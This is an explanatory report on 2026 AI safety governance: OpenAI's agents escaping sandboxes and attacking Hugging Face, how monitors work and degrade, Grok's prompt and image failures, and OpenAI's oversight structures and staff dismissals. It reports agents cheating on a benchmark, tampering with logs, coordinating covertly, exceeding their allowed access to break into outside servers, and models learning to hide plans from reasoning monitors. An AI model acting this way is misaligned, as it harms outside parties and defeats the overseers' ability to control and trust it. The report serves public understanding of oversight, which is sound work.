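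Employees then use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Sandboxing now matters less, and alignment, classifiers and monitoring matter more. After public release, the company must also deal with users who want the model to cause harm, so it adds investigations that can link suspicious activity across several accounts. Outsiders test its most capable models before they go on sale.

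The safety review before each move covers both the model's behaviour and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with tools. In September 2026, OpenAI had called full safety cases an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, so an approved case may still fall well short of what an aircraft maker would have to submit.

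### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had fewer of these protections in its research systems in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI left out the classifiers that protect its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It assumed the sandboxes would keep the agents away from the internet and, in most runs, from one another.

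Both assumptions had already failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one agent used a shared internal service to ask others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began using the service as an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later led the security response didn't know what it meant.

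On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Staff repaired it, removed the access the agents had gained and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

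Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. It connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

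Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributes much of their behaviour to the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method too. They attacked Hugging Face partly to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued with it.

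OpenAI asked outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

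According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings on motive, the agents developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The break-in grew out of that effort. The incident shows how far a model may go to complete a task that its developers never meant to be impossible, but it is a poor example of a model seeking power for its own sake.

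METR's access to OpenAI was later disputed, and the investigation had a narrow scope from the start. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The web edition by Wijk and colleagues says the period began on 26 June. With either starting date, the investigation left out what staff had seen in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. It can therefore explain what the agents did much better than why the company was slow to respond.

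Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The advice on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, when the run could still easily be stopped. It may have been an honest misjudgement, since the activity seemed confined to OpenAI's own systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI, counts the break-in among 80 incidents that show a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. Those are allegations, and the published timeline doesn't show that a launch date influenced the decision to continue.

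### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the research model behind most of the attack, paused some of its training and rebuilt its research systems with stronger isolation. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In August, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

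A serious alert now goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Engineers working on NASA's space shuttle Columbia had faced the same burden.

The next sandbox failure came on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI found out the same day. Monitoring detected the failure within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

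In November OpenAI announced a central switch for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The switch would have saved little time in September if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by stopping a job automatically when a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

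These safeguards use computing capacity and delay research and releases. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers (the computing a model uses to produce its output). With a fixed supply of chips, monitoring everything would therefore reduce a company's model output by about a sixth, because 100 units of capacity would have to cover 83 units of work and 17 of monitoring. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also reports that OpenAI admitted its measures slow down releases.

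### Why monitoring can weaken by itself

OpenAI's monitors start with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. These detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful programs, which read the model's written reasoning and check its actions. The written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal an intention before the model acts on it. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

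The agents in the Hugging Face incident were fairly easy to read, because they wrote about their doubts, their discoveries and the "swarm" they had joined. When OpenAI searched its records afterwards, it found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This increase could have served as a warning, but OpenAI found it using new monitors that it had improved with the benefit of hindsight.

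Later models' written reasoning may reveal less about their plans. In 2025 Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to leave the plan out and often went on cheating. Anthropic risked the same effect when it accidentally rewarded models for their written reasoning.

A monitor that catches 98% of 1,000 dangerous actions misses 20. If the next model's reasoning reveals less and the monitor's catch rate drops to 90%, it misses 100. This can happen without anyone switching the monitor off or cutting its budget, and a dashboard would still show it running on every job.

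OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman therefore proposed that the industry agree on capability limits. Under their proposal, a developer wanting to cross the first limit would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. This condition is sensible because monitoring is the safeguard that a stronger model is likely to weaken. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

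### Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. Much of its behaviour depends on a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives with each request. Staff can edit these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so the prompt is among the easiest safeguards to improve or weaken.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and bypassed its code review. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

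Less than two months later, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the new instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. In an apology four days later, it blamed a separate software update that had brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. The update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

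A required review of each edit could have stopped the change in May if the employee had been unable to bypass it. It would have helped less in July, when xAI itself had chosen to make Grok more provocative and an update had unexpectedly restored instructions that also encouraged provocative replies. The monitoring xAI had promised did not prevent 16 hours of exposure either. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

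### The sexualised images of early 2026

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images, so the figure for children depends on roughly 100 pictures. Even a much lower total would be a serious failure, because xAI's usage rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people.

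On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image creation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but also made creating them a paid feature. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another on the day of X's second change, and the European Commission announced its own on 26 January. X seems to have tightened the limits because of outside pressure, although the order of events doesn't prove this. The speed of the change shows that the safeguard had been technically feasible from the start.

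CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had complained at an internal meeting about restrictions on Grok's image tool, and that three people from xAI's small safety team had announced their departures around the same time. The report doesn't establish that they left because of the meeting or that they could have prevented the images. In February a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI.

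Musk answered that safety was everybody's job, and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. The criticism has some merit, since some safety teams are cut off from their companies' decisions, and Microsoft gave a similar reason for moving its ethics staff into product teams. But if safety was everybody's job at xAI, somebody should have tested whether an image editor on a public social network would undress people in photos, and should have had the authority to delay its release.

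### Does a safeguard in code need a defender?

The table sets out who could weaken each safeguard and how anybody would find out.

| Safeguard | Who can weaken it | Who would notice | What it costs | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment training | Researchers who design the rewards | Testers, before the model advances | Extra training and tests | New work for every model |
| OpenAI's sandboxes | Engineers who grant access to networks and shared services | Monitors, or the company a model breaks into | Rebuilt systems and paused research | Constant attack tests |
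| OpenAI's classifiers | Staff who run tests without them | Few people, if the test is internal | Refusals of legitimate requests | Updates for new kinds of misuse |
| OpenAI's monitors | Managers who decide which runs to cover | Few people, until an incident | About 20% more inference computing | Checks that models are still readable |
| Grok's instructions | xAI staff with access to the code | Users of X, within hours | Very little | Review of every edit |
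| Grok's image limits | xAI's managers | Victims and regulators | Fewer images, perhaps fewer subscribers | Tests with newly worded requests |

Inertia protects some safeguards. Control Room checks every request for model output in the research systems, so a researcher can't avoid it by leaving a few lines out of an experiment. Most safety systems are easy to neglect because work continues without them. If Control Room breaks, it denies all requests, which stops research and gives the people in the greatest hurry the strongest reason to get it repaired. They would also have a reason to ask for a way around it, so the design works only if somebody can refuse them.

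Exemptions are a bigger weakness. OpenAI says the protections in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, it had a working safeguard and wasn't using it on the models that most needed it. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the classifiers, since a test of hacking ability is useless if a filter stops the hacking. But it could have turned off the blocking and still used the classifiers to alert staff, without invalidating the test.

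Safeguards also become outdated. When OpenAI tried out a model that could work on a task for much longer than earlier ones, it paused employees' use of the model after incidents and rebuilt the safety system. The new version examined whole sequences of actions, and staff wrote tests based on the failures they had seen. Without people to do this work, the old system would have kept running and missed dangers that only appear over many steps.

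Organisational pressure can also affect a safeguard's settings. In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks a million runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, which produces 100 false alarms a day. Each could interrupt research for half an hour or more. If a manager raises the alarm threshold until only ten remain, researchers are interrupted less often, but the monitor probably misses more real incidents while still officially covering every run.

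Technical safeguards seem to outlast the people who build them, at least for a while, but they give little protection against whoever controls them. xAI's leaders could loosen Grok's limits as easily as tighten them. OpenAI's safeguards are harder for one researcher to remove, but its managers still decide where the safeguards apply and how much computing power they get.

A safety team therefore needs authority over exemptions as much as it needs engineers. It could keep a list of every run that lacks a standard safeguard, showing who approved each exemption and when the approval expires. Expiry dates would force regular reviews, which many of NASA's shuttle waivers had gone years without.

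## OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation and the board committee that can stop a release

The reliability of OpenAI's safeguards depends on the managers who decide where they apply and the people who can overrule those managers. In October 2025 two state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about the powers of a board committee that can stop a release. In July 2026 the company put its safety teams under an executive who also works on the research side. Both arrangements were tested over the next three months, when OpenAI paused training twice, released the first model it had rated Critical, and held back that model's successor.

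### The new reporting line

Johannes Heidecke had been OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, responsible for work on alignment and for tests of dangerous capabilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a Wired report of 10 July, quotes the memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the reorganisation to staff. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Heidecke was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese.

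| | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head |
| That person's manager | Not named in press accounts of the memo | Mia Glaese |
| Glaese's job | Vice president of research and head of alignment | Vice president of research and safety |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | Preparedness team under Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leads for each risk, all reporting to Jain |

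How much independence the safety teams lost depends on whom Heidecke reported to before the reorganisation. If it was Chen, the change probably just put Glaese between Chen and the head of safety. If it was the chief executive, the head of safety lost a reporting line that bypassed the research division.

Chen's memo came before OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, so the reorganisation wasn't a response to it. The timing also means the new structure can't be blamed for the warnings that staff missed in May and June.

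### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to lead the team, moved to studying self-improving AI. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, called the change streamlining.

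On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

OpenAI has divided responsibility by type of risk among senior researchers, and it says all of them report to Jain. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether these researchers still form a team.

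It matters who combines the separate assessments, because a model that is good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than each assessment suggests on its own. It could use one ability to get more computing power for the other. Jain could combine the assessments, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. OpenAI could divide the team's work without amending its Preparedness Framework, since the 2025 version assigned the team no duties.

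### The argument over merging safety with research

Chen argued that merging the teams would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Merging could also help because people may file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and the engineers who could fix a problem may never read the team's assessments. In 2024, after OpenAI closed Superalignment, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping that team apart from other researchers might have created an us-versus-them dynamic.

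The objection is that the safety team now answers to the people whose work it judges. Critics cited in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* say that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. If separate executives ran research and safety, someone above them would have to hear both sides of a disagreement about a model. An executive responsible for both can settle it herself, and the chief executive and the board may never learn of it. The EU's code of practice also calls for a risk executive separate from research. Glaese can't easily fill that role, although somebody else at OpenAI might.

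Later events support the critics less than they might have expected. OpenAI had a separate head of safety on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test behind the Hugging Face attack could continue. Under the merged structure, the company slowed work on one valuable model and withheld another. But politicians and reporters were watching OpenAI closely after the attack, which made caution easier to defend inside the company. A better test of the merged structure would be whether OpenAI accepts an expensive delay when few outsiders are paying attention.

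There isn't much evidence yet that merging the teams improved the models either. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the attack. The test tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI attributes this large improvement to several long-running alignment projects, which probably began well before July. Astra's successor then failed the company's safety requirements under the same managers.

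### How the Safety and Security Committee got its powers

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as an advisory body with a conflict of interest. When the board created it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and these four directors made up half of that board. Fortune (2024) noted that critics might object to Altman overseeing safety at the company he ran.

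The Decoder reported that in September 2024 the committee became an independent oversight body with the power to delay a release, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Altman was no longer a member. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a new reasoning model, and OpenAI said the committee would receive regular reports on later models. But the board had given the committee these powers and could still take them back.

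That became harder in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make money for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and California's supervises charitable assets in that state, so both could have objected. They agreed not to in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

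- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and stays outside the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its members.
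- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- If the nonprofit and the company can't agree on what staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.
- California's attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

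The rule about the mission addresses the problem of the launch manager who weighed $60m in lost sales against half the expected harm. A director who follows the rule must ignore the $60m but can still count any public benefit from an earlier release.

OpenAI's managers can't cancel these terms on their own, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes. This makes the committee a structural protection. The attorney general's position is weaker, because the office receives notice of a change but can't block it.

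The terms also cover the committee in much more detail than the teams whose work it depends on. No clause expressly requires OpenAI to consult anybody before it merges its safety teams with research or divides up the Preparedness team's work. The approval right might cover such a reorganisation, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines that right. The committee's power over training is unclear for the same reason. Its remit includes model development, but the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. The uncertainty matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

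### How the committee has used them

Opinions on the committee differed from the start. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

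Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back.

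His testimony, given under oath, is a good answer to Weissman, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. The informal delays may matter more, because they suggest that the company routinely waits for the committee's review. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have that kind of everyday power.

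The committee's weakness is its lack of independent information. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has any staff of its own, and its members are part-time. Without staff, it would learn about a model mainly from the company's safety teams, which now report to Glaese. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board could insist on independent analysts and have the company pay for them. When the campaign published its review in September, however, every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

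Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

### Paul Christiano joins

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. He can attend meetings of the company's board but can't vote. The attorneys general's terms also required the nonprofit to have a second director, besides Kolter, who isn't on the company's board by late October. Christiano's appointment seems to meet that requirement, and it didn't require any director who serves on both boards to give up a seat.

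In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He said that joining the board didn't mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify from outside.

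Someone with Christiano's background can question a test result without an expert to explain it, which partly makes up for the lack of staff. But his appointment means the government loses some of his expertise. He is keeping his government post as a technical adviser, but in that role he will take no part in any model evaluations or in matters involving OpenAI.

### Four decisions without a named decision-maker

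The Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, so Altman or someone he chose presumably approved Astra's release. OpenAI mostly writes "we" in its public posts, and its three posts about Astra between 7 August and 1 September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Evidence behind it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
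| August pauses | Not disclosed; Altman explained the reasons | The Hugging Face attack and early tests of Astra | Two weeks of some training, and a longer hold on the largest run |
| Astra rated Critical and released with limits | Not disclosed | Benchmarks and expert tests | A later release and restricted cybersecurity features |
| September training pause | Not disclosed | An agent that reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days of training and evaluation |
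| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Not disclosed; Jain commented | Failure to meet safety requirements | The loss or delay of an upcoming release |

### The August pauses

Right after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research systems, then let projects resume one by one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

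Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the Preparedness Framework required this slowdown. If so, it is one of the clearest cases of a written protocol delaying a developer's work. By contrast, Anthropic's policy required none of the company's 2026 pauses.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, is harder to credit to the framework. The company said it needed the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

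Altman told TIME that the decision to slow development wasn't about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He said OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and were advancing faster than the company had expected. The Deep View reported that he also said the slowdown had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, though he gave no figures. Two years earlier, OpenAI's managers had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips. An attack by the company's own models evidently did more to persuade the company than those requests had.

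OpenAI may have had other motives. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was actually stopping.

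These motives are hard to separate because the incidents that exposed the weak security also prompted the letter. A company might announce a short pause mainly to look careful, or because it needed two weeks for repairs. OpenAI's work during the pause favours the second explanation, since the new monitoring alone takes up computing power that the company could have used for its products.

### Rating and releasing Astra

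The evidence for Astra's Critical rating was strong. OpenAI tested the model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. While attacking them, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

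Whether the safeguards were good enough is much more a matter of judgement, because the framework sets no figure for how low the risk has to be. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, somebody who tried five tricks would get past Astra's refusals about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915^5), compared with 93% for Sol. OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring to catch people who get that far, so the real risk should be lower.

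OpenAI therefore limited the release. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and the company warned other users that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. Altman said the Trump administration had reviewed the model before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The review was voluntary, and the White House hasn't published the rules for it, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was.

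The SSC's power to stop a release that the company's thresholds allow seems well suited to a case like this. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards under a framework that it had meant to update before any model became this dangerous. The committee may have studied the evidence closely and agreed with the company, or it may have had little time to examine it. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning about Astra and OpenAI's statement that the model was safe enough to release.

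### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the sandbox failure of 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. That article dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits the length of the pause.

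OpenAI resumed training under tighter restrictions. After the July attack, it had left a few internet connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication, and it now had its own AI agents look for weaknesses in them. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company then decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access.

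In its original article on the Preparedness team, TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce the next pause itself or somebody else would discover it. OpenAI passed that test in September, when it announced the pause within days.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, while training was still paused and a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* cites CNBC's confirmation that the company would not release the model because it had failed to meet safety requirements. Jain said in a statement that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, but didn't specify what had gone wrong. OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 range the week before and said more were coming soon, which reduced the commercial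 loss.

In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how it holds back a model that needs more time to meet the company's standards, so it may still release some version of Astra.

This is the best evidence that safety staff at OpenAI kept some influence after the reorganisation. The company was preparing to release the model but gave up the launch, at an awkward moment, after finding that the model fell short. The evidence doesn't show which person or group insisted on this. If Jain's staff recommended holding the model back and Glaese or Altman agreed, safety staff inside research can still stop a product, at least when managers are willing to listen. If the managers wanted to go ahead and the SSC refused, the protection came from the agreement with the attorneys general, and the reorganisation may still have weakened the safety teams.

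## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the safety of its models. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they followed its norms and that it never told them in writing what they had done wrong. The dispute raises the question of how freely safety staff can speak, especially to the outsiders who check a developer's work.

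### What the three worked on

After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which describes their work on several safeguards that the company relies on. Korbak studied monitorability and investigated why it had declined in models of Astra's generation. Wang co-led the programme that produces safety cases. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation company Apollo Research, worked on alignment tests. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

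The researchers also criticised their employer in public. In a post reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI had tolerated such remarks, which is weak evidence that it did not dismiss the researchers for speaking out, but it may have become less tolerant.

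### How much outsiders could see

The friction began while METR was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how broad the inquiry should be. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

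Glaese's concern was legitimate, but she was responsible for both protecting research and overseeing safety. Critics of the July reorganisation had worried about this kind of decision, in which one executive settles a conflict between the two.

Meanwhile, Balesni was working on a related problem. Staff at several AI companies had heard of efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Greenblatt, who still worked for Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

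On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak.

### From the leak inquiry to the letter

Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats had disappearing messages turned on. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. In a post printed in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the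 company no longer trusted him and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The three researchers addressed their letter to three oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

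KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that on 7 October an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers posted the letter the next day. On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express printed the statement in full.

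### The accusations and the answers

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. He says talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers say the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI says all three broke its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It hasn't disclosed what information it means, who received it or which rule applied.

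Korbak used both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the agents' records. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI cited their disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved Signal but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The use of disappearing messages is poor evidence of whether Korbak leaked information. He calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also delete the record that could have cleared him, so a company looking for a leak has good reason to dislike them. An approved encrypted channel that kept a copy for both parties would have avoided this problem.

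Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property. He denies doing so. All three deny being the source for The Information and say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to reporters. OpenAI hasn't publicly accused any of them by name of the leak to The Information.

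Unlike the other cases, Wang's has little to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but the department didn't, and her phone combined the two inboxes. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company objected to.

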